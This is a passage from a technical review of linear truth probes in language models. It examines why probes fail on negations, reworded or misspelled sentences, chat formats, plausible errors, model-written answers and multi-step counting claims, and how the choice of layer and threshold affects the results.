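From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe performed about the same, although one was a neural network and the others were linear. This is good evidence that the type of classifier doesn't explain the failures. The trend with capability is less certain, because a probe that barely beats guessing counts as a success under the threshold of 0.5.

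A failure also doesn't rule out a general truth direction, as Ying and colleagues argue and the Paris example illustrates. To test for one, researchers have to fit a direction on statements both with and without "not", as Bürger and colleagues did.

Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer in each model, and the result depends heavily on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on only the affirmative city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each one on the negated city sentences. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negations was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes classified the negations well.

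To see what had changed, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of Bürger's two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. If these shares reflect squared lengths, the polarity-sensitive component is nearly twice as long as the general one, close to the proportions in the Paris example. At layer 12, each direction explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share shrank.

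Bürger and colleagues had also looked at layer 12, in LLaMA-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional picture as a stage the model passes through while it computes whether a statement is true, not as its final representation of truth. This interpretation is persuasive for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two axes went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

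It also affects how to interpret Bao and colleagues' results for the two 8B models, which came from layers 12 and 13. The two components are nearly equal in those layers, so small differences between topics could decide whether a probe transfers, and passing on four of six topics is about what one might expect. The same models might pass on more topics if probed a few layers later.

But depth can't be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, well after the general direction should have become dominant, and most of their probes still scored below 50%. This may be because their model, LLaMA-30b, is older, or because their sentences were more varied than the city sentences. They also probed the last word instead of the full stop, which could matter too, although their preliminary tests suggested that it made little difference.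 The recovery in later layers may also not happen in every model; Poulis and colleagues tested none with more than 9 billion parameters.

### What this means for the dataset

At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher with only affirmative city sentences would see an almost perfect score on held-out data and no sign of a problem. Adding more cities or balancing the countries more carefully would not reveal the problem, because association matches truth in every affirmative sentence the table can produce. Testing the probe on the Spanish sentences might not reveal it either, since association matches truth there too.

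The missing negated sentences take almost no work to generate, because the same script can add "not" and reverse the labels. Where a relation has a natural opposite, as "larger than" does, sentences using the opposite serve a similar purpose. Free-form statements are harder to negate in bulk, because a script has to find the right verb and someone has to check that the result is clearly true or false.

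The training set should contain about as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, since a small minority of negations cancels very little. Test scores for the two kinds should be reported separately. If 90% of the test sentences are affirmative, a probe that gets 99% of those right and 1% of the negated ones right has an overall accuracy of 89%, and it looks like a good probe with a few errors. If the two kinds are equally common, the same probe scores 50% and looks as if it had learned nothing. Neither total shows that the probe separates true from false almost perfectly within each kind but reverses its answers when "not" appears.

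## What happens when the same facts are worded or formatted differently?

Researchers can change how a sentence is expressed without changing its claim, as adding "not" would. For example, they can add a typo, rewrite a textbook sentence as a doctor's shorthand, or place the sentence in a chat message. A probe trained on a single sentence template has only one wording to learn from, and these changes help measure how much that limits the probe.

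### Transfer and separability

Studies of rewording use two tests that are easy to confuse. A transfer test trains a probe on the original wording and applies it, unchanged, to the new wording to see whether the old truth direction still works. A separability test checks whether true and false sentences can still be told apart from their activations at all, by training a new probe on the new wording and scoring it on held-out sentences with that wording.

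In this invented example, each activation consists of two numbers, and all sentences in the same class have the same activation. The old probe uses only the first number and classifies a sentence as true if that number is above zero.

| Effect of the new wording | True sentences | False sentences | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
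| Rotates the truth direction | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merges true and false | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifts every activation | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If a probe transfers well to a new wording, the true and false sentences in that wording must be separable, because the probe's direction already separates them. Another direction might still separate them even when transfer is poor. The shifted wording gets perfect scores on both tests, but the old probe would classify every sentence in it as true. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on how the sentences are ranked, not on the probe's threshold.

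Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether their probes transferred to negated sentences, and most failed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested separability instead, by training and testing probes on negated versions of the sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's True-False collection. The AUROC was about the same as on the original sentences, so they conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probes and not from the model's representations.

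That conclusion may overestimate the model, because a new probe trained only on negated sentences can succeed by learning that "Paris" together with "France" now means "false".

### Typos, inverted sentences and translations

Haller and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. Besides negating the sentences, they added one to five random character errors, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, inverted the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated the sentences into French and Spanish. For each version they trained a linear probe and a small neural network. They also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

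To put the changes on one scale, they measured each version's average perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. A higher perplexity means that the model gave the text's tokens lower probabilities on average, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that the text is less similar to the training text.

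In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False sentences, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The researchers summarise the fall by plotting one point per version, with perplexity on the horizontal axis and AUROC on the vertical, and fitting a straight line. A steeper downward slope is supposed to mean a more fragile representation. These are the slopes on the True-False collection:

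| Model | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes "standardized". If they had divided each variable by its own standard deviation, each slope would equal the correlation and could not be below −1. But several slopes are below −1, including −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They must therefore have scaled the variables another way, perhaps across all the models at once. A slope of −0.46 doesn't mean that AUROC fell by 0.46.

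If the models do share one perplexity scale, the slopes also depend on how much perplexity rises. Suppose two models both fall from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.80, but perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in one and from 10 to 25 in the other. The second model's slope is 2.7 times as steep, even though the drop in AUROC is the same. Large models generally have lower perplexities, so this could explain some of the apparent fragility of Llama 3.1 70B.

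A flat slope is also ambiguous, because a probe that never beat guessing would produce one. Haller and colleagues leave the 1B model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The same caution might apply to the linear probe on Gemma 3 4B, whose slope rounds to zero on all four datasets they used.

### Unfamiliar wording or damaged text?

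Perplexity rises when a correct sentence is worded unusually, but also when errors make it harder to understand. Adding a stray symbol every five characters to "The city of Lima is in Peru." puts five symbols into seven words. If the probe then does worse, the model may have failed to identify Lima.

Random typos can change what a sentence claims while its true or false label stays the same. One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", and one wrong digit gives hydrogen a different atomic number. Sentences generated from tables are especially vulnerable because their truth depends on one or two short entries. The same number of typos would usually do less harm in a long exam question.

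Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against OLMo's published training text by counting how often each sentence's six-token sequences occur there. Across versions of the True-False collection, perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69. This supports perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity, but it doesn't rule out damage to the sentences, which also makes sequences rare. For example, altering one token in the middle of a ten-token sentence changes all five of its six-token sequences.

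The inverted sentences are better evidence, since they contain no misspellings. Their AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in their perplexity, as it did for typos and punctuation. Translation doesn't fit this pattern. It lowered AUROC substantially without measurably raising perplexity. Translation errors may explain part of the drop. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages, because when a tokenizer splits foreign words into more pieces, the word endings are easy to predict and lower the average.

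Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the original sentences, then used that layer for every altered version. If truth becomes readable later in the model when the wording is odd, a later layer might have separated the altered sentences better. The experiment shows that true and false sentences become harder to separate at a fixed layer when the text is odd or damaged. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the model's knowledge depends on familiar phrasing, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a more realistic test.

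### The same facts in four styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests how well probes transfer across more natural rewordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 questions from a medical exam, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes, and internet slang. The researchers trained logistic probes on 400 facts in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

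The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook wording and 0.095 lower on the other three styles. The doctor's notes caused the largest drop in all four models. Filtering out rewrites that changed the facts made almost no difference, so altered facts are a less likely explanation for this drop than for the drop with random typos. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to style, but the drop is about a third of the probe's 0.275 advantage over guessing on textbook wording. They chose the best layer separately for each style on the test data, and other ways of choosing the layer gave drops between 0.08 and 0.16.

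The notes and the slang had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam text, and AUROC fell more on the styles with higher perplexity, in the same direction as Haller and colleagues' result. However, these are transfer scores, so an AUROC of about 0.68 on the new styles shows that the activations still separate true from false at least that well.

Difference-in-means was somewhat more robust than logistic regression, losing 0.075 on average. We would expect this if logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel irrelevant features of the textbook sentences, and those features change with the style.

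Results vary widely between two other studies of answers to questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trains probes on plain answers and tests them on unseen questions whose answers have openings such as "To be precise," or "Simply put,". The AUROC is 0.926, but this is a mild test because the answer doesn't change. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a fall from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions are paraphrased. Its direction comes from models trained to give wrong answers, so the direction may detect the effects of that training instead of truth. Swapping a few words lowered the score about as much as translating the question into another language and back, which suggests that the amount of rewording was not the main problem.

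### From statements to joined sentences and questions

Bao and colleagues tested transfer across larger changes of form. They trained the same four kinds of probe from their negation experiment, this time on both affirmative and negated statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The training data covered the same facts, so only the form was new.

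In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, both for sentences joined with "and" and for those joined with "or". Scores were higher for "and" than for "or" on animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Probes on more capable Llama models generally did better, and those on Mistral-7B also scored above 0.5. On a control version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on plain animal sentences, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so they depend on something the model learned.

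An AUROC above 0.5 is a weak criterion, since a probe that tracked only the truth of the second statement could reach about 0.79 on sets like Marks and Tegmark's. Meeting it shows that the direction still responds to truth in the new form, but not that the model has computed whether the whole sentence is true.

To test probes on question answering, Bao and colleagues used 50 items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and short answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to TriviaQA questions. An MMLU prompt contains a question and four options and ends with a letter such as "B", so a probe trained on whole statements has to work on the activation for a single letter.

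The probes transferred to both collections and usually did better when the prompt began with solved examples. On MMLU, five examples helped almost as much when three had wrong answers as when all five were correct, so the examples may have helped mainly by making the format clear. Poulis and colleagues describe transfer to questions as weaker than transfer to joined sentences.

Probes trained on MMLU itself generally had lower AUROCs on it than probes trained on the simple statements, even though training on the target format should help. The model may not know many of the answers, as with the trivia questions in Azizian and colleagues' study. If so, the labels would be a noisier training signal than those for well-known facts. Whatever the reason, a poor score on a separability test can come from poor training data as well as from the model. A probe trained on clean sentences might similarly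 do better on Haller and colleagues' misspelled sentences than one trained on the misspellings.

Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, about 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. It accepted far more answers than were correct, which suggests that its threshold was too lenient for the new format.

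### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether probes trained on raw text still work in a chat format. It trains the probes on Marks and Tegmark's sentences and applies them to held-out sentences placed in a user's message, taking the activation at the end of the sentence in both cases. The AUROC is 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 when the format doesn't change.

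Transfer in Llama works only in the deeper layers, and it drops to chance between layers 24 and 30. Tests on raw text would not have revealed this, because layer 30 had the highest average AUROC (0.85) of the layers compared from 18 to 32 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. A researcher who chose a layer by that score could get a probe that transfers between topics but fails in a chat.

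At the layers where the probe still ranks true sentences above false ones, the format shifts the scores, so the role-play study reports differences between groups of statements instead of raw scores. In the shifted row of the invented table, false sentences move from −2 to 1 and true ones from 2 to 5. If the probe converts these scores to probabilities with the sigmoid function, it gives a false sentence a 73% chance of being true. With the threshold at zero, it labels every sentence true, so its accuracy is 50% even though its AUROC is 1.

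This matters when a probe has to classify one statement at a time, as a monitor for a chatbot would. Subtracting a batch's average, as Marks and Tegmark do, works only if about half of the batch is true. If 90% is true, the average in the example is 4.6 instead of the midpoint, 3. True sentences then score only 0.4 above the threshold on average, and if their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probe labels about a third of them false.

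For medical probes in one model, Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold on the estimated probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Each style had only 200 test items, so some of this variation is probably noise, but a threshold of 0.5 would clearly be unsafe. The researchers reduced the average gap between estimated probabilities and actual correctness from 0.34 to 0.14 by refitting the conversion from scores to probabilities. To do the same, someone using a probe would need labelled examples in each new format, or a way to recognise the format and apply a stored correction.

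### Several frames for each relation

Researchers could solve part of this problem by writing several sentence templates for each relation in the training set. Alongside "The city of [city] is in [country]", they might use "[country] is home to the city of [city]" and "Anyone visiting [city] is in [country]". Haller and colleagues avoided paraphrases because it is hard to produce them automatically without changing the meaning. Tables make this much easier, since one hand-written template rewords all 1,496 city sentences. Templates that end with the city would also keep the country from always being the last word.

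Using more frames would dilute features that depend on a particular wording. Suppose the difference between true and false averages in each frame consists of a shared truth component of length 1 and a frame-specific component of length 2, with all these components at right angles. Averaging the differences over $K$ frames gives a probe whose cosine with the truth component is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/K}} .$$

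The cosine is 0.45 with one frame and 0.75 with five. Adding frames would not shrink the association between the city and the country, because every affirmative frame contains it, so the researcher would still need negated sentences.

No published study appears to have trained a truth probe on several sentence frames per relation and tested it on a frame left out of training. Suitable frames already exist. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses five hand-written English frames per relation from an earlier collection and adds five in Persian, but it uses them to test factual recall rather than to train truth probes.

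Training a probe on an equal mix of all four medical styles, with the same number of facts, recovered 0.061 of the 0.095 lost on the three non-textbook styles and lowered the score on textbook wording by at most 0.03. The mix helped with the hardest style, but averaged over all four styles, the mixed probe scored 0.729, about the same as the 0.728 for a probe trained only on patients' language. Because the mix included every style used in the test, the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps with wording that was not in the training data.

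A table would make that test easy to set up. A researcher could train a probe on four frames and 80% of the cities, then score it separately on new cities in the old frames, old cities in a fifth frame, and new cities in the fifth frame. The difference between its scores on new cities in the old frames and in the fifth would show how much the new wording hurts performance. A second probe, trained on the fifth frame, would show how much of that drop comes from the first probe's direction and how much from the model's activations.

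## Do the probes work on harder claims and on sentences a model writes?

Most sentences made from tables are easy to judge. Checking one takes a single fact, or two if it contains "and", and a false sentence made by inserting a random wrong object is often absurd. A probe that monitors a language model would also have to handle plausible errors, claims that take several steps to check, and sentences the model wrote itself. Servedio and colleagues tested probes on plausible errors and model-written sentences, while Poulis and colleagues kept the city table and made the claims more complicated.

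### Plausible errors

Servedio and colleagues reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then made four criticisms of the data. Two of them, the rigid frames and the properties with few possible values, were discussed earlier. They also objected that the sentences differ from what the model would generate on its own and that nobody had checked whether the model had learned each fact.

Their first remedy keeps the tables and frames but uses the model's perplexity to choose the wrong objects. For each fact, a script puts every value from the relevant column into the frame and measures the perplexity of each resulting sentence. Suppose the column lists 50 countries, and the sentences "Lima is a city in [country]" have these invented perplexities:

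| Country | Perplexity | Chance of becoming the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 38 | 34% |
| Peru (true) | 40 | – |
| Ecuador | 42 | 33% |
| Bolivia | 43 | 33% |
| Spain | 60 | 0 |
| The other 45 | 61 to 238 | 0 |

The true sentence must be among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, here the lowest five. Otherwise, Servedio and colleagues assume that the model doesn't know the fact and drop it. The sentence with Peru ranks second, so they keep the fact about Lima. The script then keeps only the wrong countries whose sentences have a perplexity below 44, which is 1.1 times that of the true sentence. This leaves Chile, Ecuador and Bolivia.

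To choose among them, the script rescales the perplexities so that the lowest in the whole column becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $r(c)$ is the rescaled value for country $c$, its probability is

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{-r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-r(c')}},$$

where the sum runs over the remaining wrong countries. For Ecuador, $r$ is 4/200, or 0.02, so its weight is almost the same as Chile's. Since $r$ is always between 0 and 1, no candidate can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as another. A last step keeps at most ten candidates and trims the least likely ones, which changes nothing here. The limit of 1.1 therefore does most of the work.

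The same limit removes facts that the model has learned very well. If the perplexity were 20 for Peru and at least 38 for every other country, no wrong country would fall below 22, and the script could not make a false sentence. This fits the method, because Servedio and colleagues wanted to imitate cases where the model is uncertain between the right answer and plausible alternatives. The script probably also excludes properties with few possible values. An element's standard state has three possible values, and 10% of three is less than one, so no such fact can qualify unless the script rounds up.

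The result is a much smaller dataset. For Llama 2, 1,570 of the 5,472 sentences on the five table-made topics remain. These are the accuracies at layer 16, always on a topic that the probe was not trained on:

| Topic | Original sentences | Refined sentences | Original training, original test | Original training, refined test | Refined training, refined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 674 | 92% | 89% | 93% |
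| Inventions | 876 | 336 | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Elements | 930 | 118 | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 116 | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 326 | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | | | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Part of the original score evidently came from false sentences that were too easy to spot. The score drops most for animals, where the original data include a sentence about a flying zebra. It drops little for cities, where the wrong answers were already countries and so the right kind of answer. The figures for animals and elements are rough, since a score of 60% on 116 sentences has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

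In the refined set, true and false sentences have similar average perplexities, and the false ones are often more expected. A probe that relied only on likelihood would therefore score about 50% or lower. Since accuracy is still 74%, Llama 2's activations must contain something besides how expected a sentence is that separates true from false. This test shows that without using negation.

The evidence is weaker for OPT-6.7b. With the original training data, probes on its best layer average about 65% accuracy on the refined sentences, compared with 71% on the original ones. At layer 16, the probe gets only 38% of the refined animal sentences right. A probe that relied partly on likelihood would fall below 50% in this way, although with 114 sentences, chance may also have contributed.

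Training on plausible errors didn't clearly help. It raised Llama 2's average by 2 points at layer 16 but lowered it from 71% to 64% at layer 24. The refined training set is much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

The method may also introduce a new confound. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave certain property values low perplexity whatever the subject was. The script will tend to choose these values repeatedly, so most sentences that contain them could be false. In one false sentence about the crocodile's habitat, it replaced "various" with "grassland/savanna", a mistake a person is unlikely to make. Testing on held-out topics reduces this problem, because a probe that has learned which habitats usually appear in false sentences can't use that to judge sentences about companies.

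### Answers to trivia questions

The second remedy is to drop the frames and have the model write the sentences. Servedio and colleagues gave each model questions from TriviaQA and ten solved examples showing how to answer in a full sentence. They sampled ten answers per question and had GPT-4o mini compare each one with the reference answer. They discarded very short answers and kept only questions with 40% to 60% correct answers. They reasoned that a model that always fails probably lacks the fact, whereas mixed answers suggest it has some knowledge but tends to make errors. One question about King Arthur produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

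This gave about 5,000 sentences for each model, drawn from 14 quiz websites. The researchers trained probes on sentences from 13 websites and tested them on the fourteenth. Probes on the best layer averaged 59% accuracy for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT. Choosing a better threshold made no real difference.

These probes were trained on model-written answers, so the 59% doesn't measure how well training on table-made sentences transfers. Servedio and colleagues report that in an appendix, where Llama 2 probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences mostly scored between 56% and 65% at layer 16, depending on the website. On their conference poster, Servedio and colleagues state that probes trained on the original dataset don't generalise, but the table next to that statement shows results for probes trained on TriviaQA answers.

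Training the probes on the model's own sentences instead of table-made ones didn't substantially improve the scores on TriviaQA, or on two other question collections that the researchers converted in the same way. On five topics from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension collection, the table-trained Llama 2 probes average 56% at layer 16, and those trained on model-written SQuAD answers average 53%. On TruthfulQA, both kinds stay close to 50%. These results suggest that the low scores are due mostly to the test rather than to the table-made training data, although the model-written training sets from SQuAD and TruthfulQA have only a few hundred sentences each.

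### Why the scores are so low

Servedio and colleagues suggest that trivia facts are more nuanced than the facts in the tables. That is plausible, but the new test differs from the old one in several other ways.

Some of the labels are probably wrong. GPT-4o mini can misjudge an answer, and the reference answer can itself be wrong. One of the solved examples in the prompt names Norway as the first European country to abolish capital punishment, although San Marino did so decades earlier. But errors in the test labels alone could not explain the drop. If a probe has accuracy $A$ on correctly labelled sentences and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

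$$A(1-\varepsilon)+(1-A)\varepsilon .$$

To turn 83% into 59%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 36%. A model that compares short answers with a reference should do much better. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a similar judge on four kinds of question. The judge accepted every correct answer, and between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the kind of question. Those questions were easier to grade, so GPT-4o mini may have made more mistakes, but it is unlikely to have mislabelled a third of the sentences.

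The age and size of the models probably matter. When Bao and colleagues pooled affirmative, negated and joined sentences, Llama-2-7B clearly separated true from false on only one of six topics, Spanish translations. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the probe they used to filter TriviaQA answers would be 64% accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is only 5 points above Llama 2's result, and Bao and colleagues did not restrict their test to questions with mixed answers.

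That restriction makes the task considerably harder. In an ordinary collection of answers, a probe can do well by recognising hard questions, which are more often answered wrongly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much this can help when predicting whether a model's answer will be correct from activations recorded before the model states it. The activations alone reach an AUROC of 0.683, while a few features of the question combined with the model's log probabilities reach 0.681. Servedio and colleagues remove most of this help by including about as many correct answers as incorrect ones for each question, much as each city appears in one true and one false sentence.

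OPT-6.7b wrote Azaria and Mitchell's 245 sentences as continuations of true statements. People labelled them, and nobody selected for mixed answers. When Servedio and colleagues repeated the test with table-trained probes, the last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.77. Its accuracy was 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 73% with one of about 0.89. For the same model, table-trained probes mostly stay below 60% accuracy on TriviaQA answers. Model-written wording therefore can't fully explain the low accuracy on TriviaQA, although the continuations may also state easier facts.

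### Ranking answers to the same question

Accuracy at one threshold can also hide what a probe detects. In one of Servedio and colleagues' examples, the probe's estimated probability of truth is 0.305 for the correct sentence, which dates South Korea's first Grand Prix to 2010, 0.291 for a sentence that gives 1999, and 0.182 for one that gives 1966. The probe ranks the correct year first but labels all three sentences false. For Roquefort cheese, it gives 0.794 to a correct sentence about sheep's milk, 0.851 to a false one about cow's milk, and 0.488 to a correct sentence with different wording. If scores shift like this from question to question, no single threshold can fix the errors.

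Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same question. For every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they check whether the correct one scores higher, and they count how often it does. Their questions still come from a table. A script turns Wikidata facts about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels into questions such as "Who is the author of [book]?" The table provides the correct answer, and the model generates up to 1,001 candidate answers, including plausible errors.

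One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scores "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080, "BMW Group" at 0.065 and three other wrong answers lower. A threshold of 0.5 would reject both correct answers, but the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them gets only three of the eight pairs right.

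Across three models and four relations, the probe always ranked more pairs correctly than any of three scores based on output probabilities. Its relative advantage over the best of those scores averaged 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama-3-8B. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers trained this probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly. They used the model's usual answer as the true example. For the false example, they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, until the model gave a wrong answer. They reasoned that a label can teach a probe about truth only if the model represents which answer is correct. Servedio and colleagues instead trained on questions with about half the answers wrong. The model may have been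 guessing on some of those questions, in which case the labels would have been little better than noise for training the probe.

Comparisons between answers to the same question can still be confounded. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe chose the correct answer in 76% of pairs where the incorrect response stated its answer earlier, but in only 52% of the other pairs, so it may have been detecting how soon the model would answer. Gekhman and colleagues' study used one-line answers, which can vary less in this way.

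Servedio and colleagues' low scores seem most likely to come from the selection of uncertain questions and the use of two older models. A direct test would be to train and score probes on their sentences in a newer model, count the correctly ranked pairs within each question, and report results separately for the questions the model usually gets right.

### Counting cities

Facts about cities offer a cleaner way to make claims harder, because the knowledge required can stay the same. Poulis and colleagues built six tasks from the city table and added three arithmetic tasks:

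| Task | Invented true example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Lima is in Peru. |
| One negated fact | The city of Lima is not in Japan. |
| Two facts | It is the case both that the city of Lima is in Peru and the city of Osaka is in Japan. |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Peru: Lima, Cusco. |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Peru: Lima, Osaka, Cusco, Lyon, Cairo. |
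| Counting for two countries | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Peru and 1 in Japan: Lima, Osaka, Cusco, Lyon, Cairo, Quito. |
| One operation | 20 + 31 = 51. |
| Two operations | (20 + 31) − 6 = 45. |
| Three operations | (20 + 30)/(12 − 7) = 10. |

They trained a linear probe for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the first four tasks, a probe tested on the task it was trained on is almost perfect by the early to middle layers. For counting five cities, probes can detect truth only late in the model, with an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25.

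Probes trained on simpler claims don't carry over to five-city counting. A probe trained on two-city counting has an AUROC of 0.57 there, although the sentences have the same form and use the same facts, possibly because the two-city sentences don't require counting. To judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Peru: Lima, Cusco", a model only has to check that both cities match the country. A probe that relied on how well the cities match the country would work on these sentences but not on longer lists, where three matching cities make "exactly 2" false.

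Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four cities. The score falls when the list reaches three cities, then only slightly further with a fourth and fifth. Sentence length is an unlikely cause, since it grows with every city. The pattern fits their view that the limit comes from having to count.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's lack of ability can't explain the 0.57, since a probe trained on the five-city task reaches 0.82. But reaching 0.82 doesn't require an exact count. A model with a rough estimate could reject "exactly 4" when only one city matches and still confuse two with three. They did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. If Llama answered nearly all the counting questions correctly, the probes would be missing a result that the model can compute. If it made many mistakes, there might be no reliable result for a probe to find. Either way,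 a probe's near-perfect accuracy on city sentences gives little assurance that it will work on claims that combine several of the same facts.

Arithmetic shows a similar decline. Probes trained on equations with one operation do well on new equations with one operation, worse on those with two, and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations has an AUROC below 0.65 on three. A natural explanation here is that the model can't do the harder calculations, because it has to finish them while processing the equation, without writing intermediate steps. The wrong answers are also at most 10 away from the right ones, so a rough estimate is little help in telling them apart.

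A detector could score well on sums by checking only the last digit. If errors from 1 to 10 are equally common, 90% of the false answers have the wrong last digit, so this check alone would give an AUROC of 0.95. But it would be useless on cities, where the one-operation probe reaches 0.96 on the three simplest tasks at layer 25. The probe transfers from sums to geography but not from sums with one operation to sums with three. The limit seems to depend less on the subject than on how much the model has to compute.

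### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments above, Llama processes each statement without an instruction. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained probes on the activation at the final colon.

The instruction changed the directions considerably, and for the simple city tasks the new directions are almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained without the instruction also lose accuracy when tested with it. The loss is sharp at some layers for single facts and their negations, and consistent for the counting tasks. Ying and colleagues showed that the ordinary cosine can exaggerate differences between probes, but the loss of accuracy shows that the change also affects how well the probes work.

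When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the directions were close to those for plain statements, so the question itself has little effect. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, so the change in direction seems to depend on the cue that an answer comes next. The model is preparing its response at that point, and the probe may be detecting the verdict it is about to give. Marks and Tegmark avoided the end of the prompt in their interventions for this reason. Directions from prompts that ask for "True" or "False" closely match those from prompts that ask for "Yes" or "No", so the verdict doesn't seem to be tied to one word.

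A control put a nonsense sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it. This also changed the directions, but by less, and transfer between tasks stayed about the same as for plain statements. The request for a judgement therefore has its own effect when combined with the cue. With both, the one-operation arithmetic probe reaches an AUROC of 1.0 on the simple city tasks, and the two-operation probe, which otherwise transfers weakly, reaches 0.96.

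A probe can still work after the prompt changes. The probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* worked inside a chat message, but they were applied at the end of the statement, whereas Poulis and colleagues moved theirs to a position after it. Researchers who train on plain sentences made from tables should therefore either apply the probe at the end of the statement or make new training data with the prompt they intend to use.

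Transfer from simple facts to counting in the longer lists stays poor with every instruction that Poulis and colleagues tried, in all four of their models (2 to 9 billion parameters). Instructions do help transfer from arithmetic to simple city facts in the Llama models, while in the Gemma models they help more with transfer from counting to those facts.

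## Do more tables and more relations make a probe more general?

Many of the probes that failed on harder claims had been trained on only one or a few topics. An obvious remedy is to add training data, either by filling the same template with more cities or by adding other relations, such as who wrote a book, and text that doesn't come from tables.

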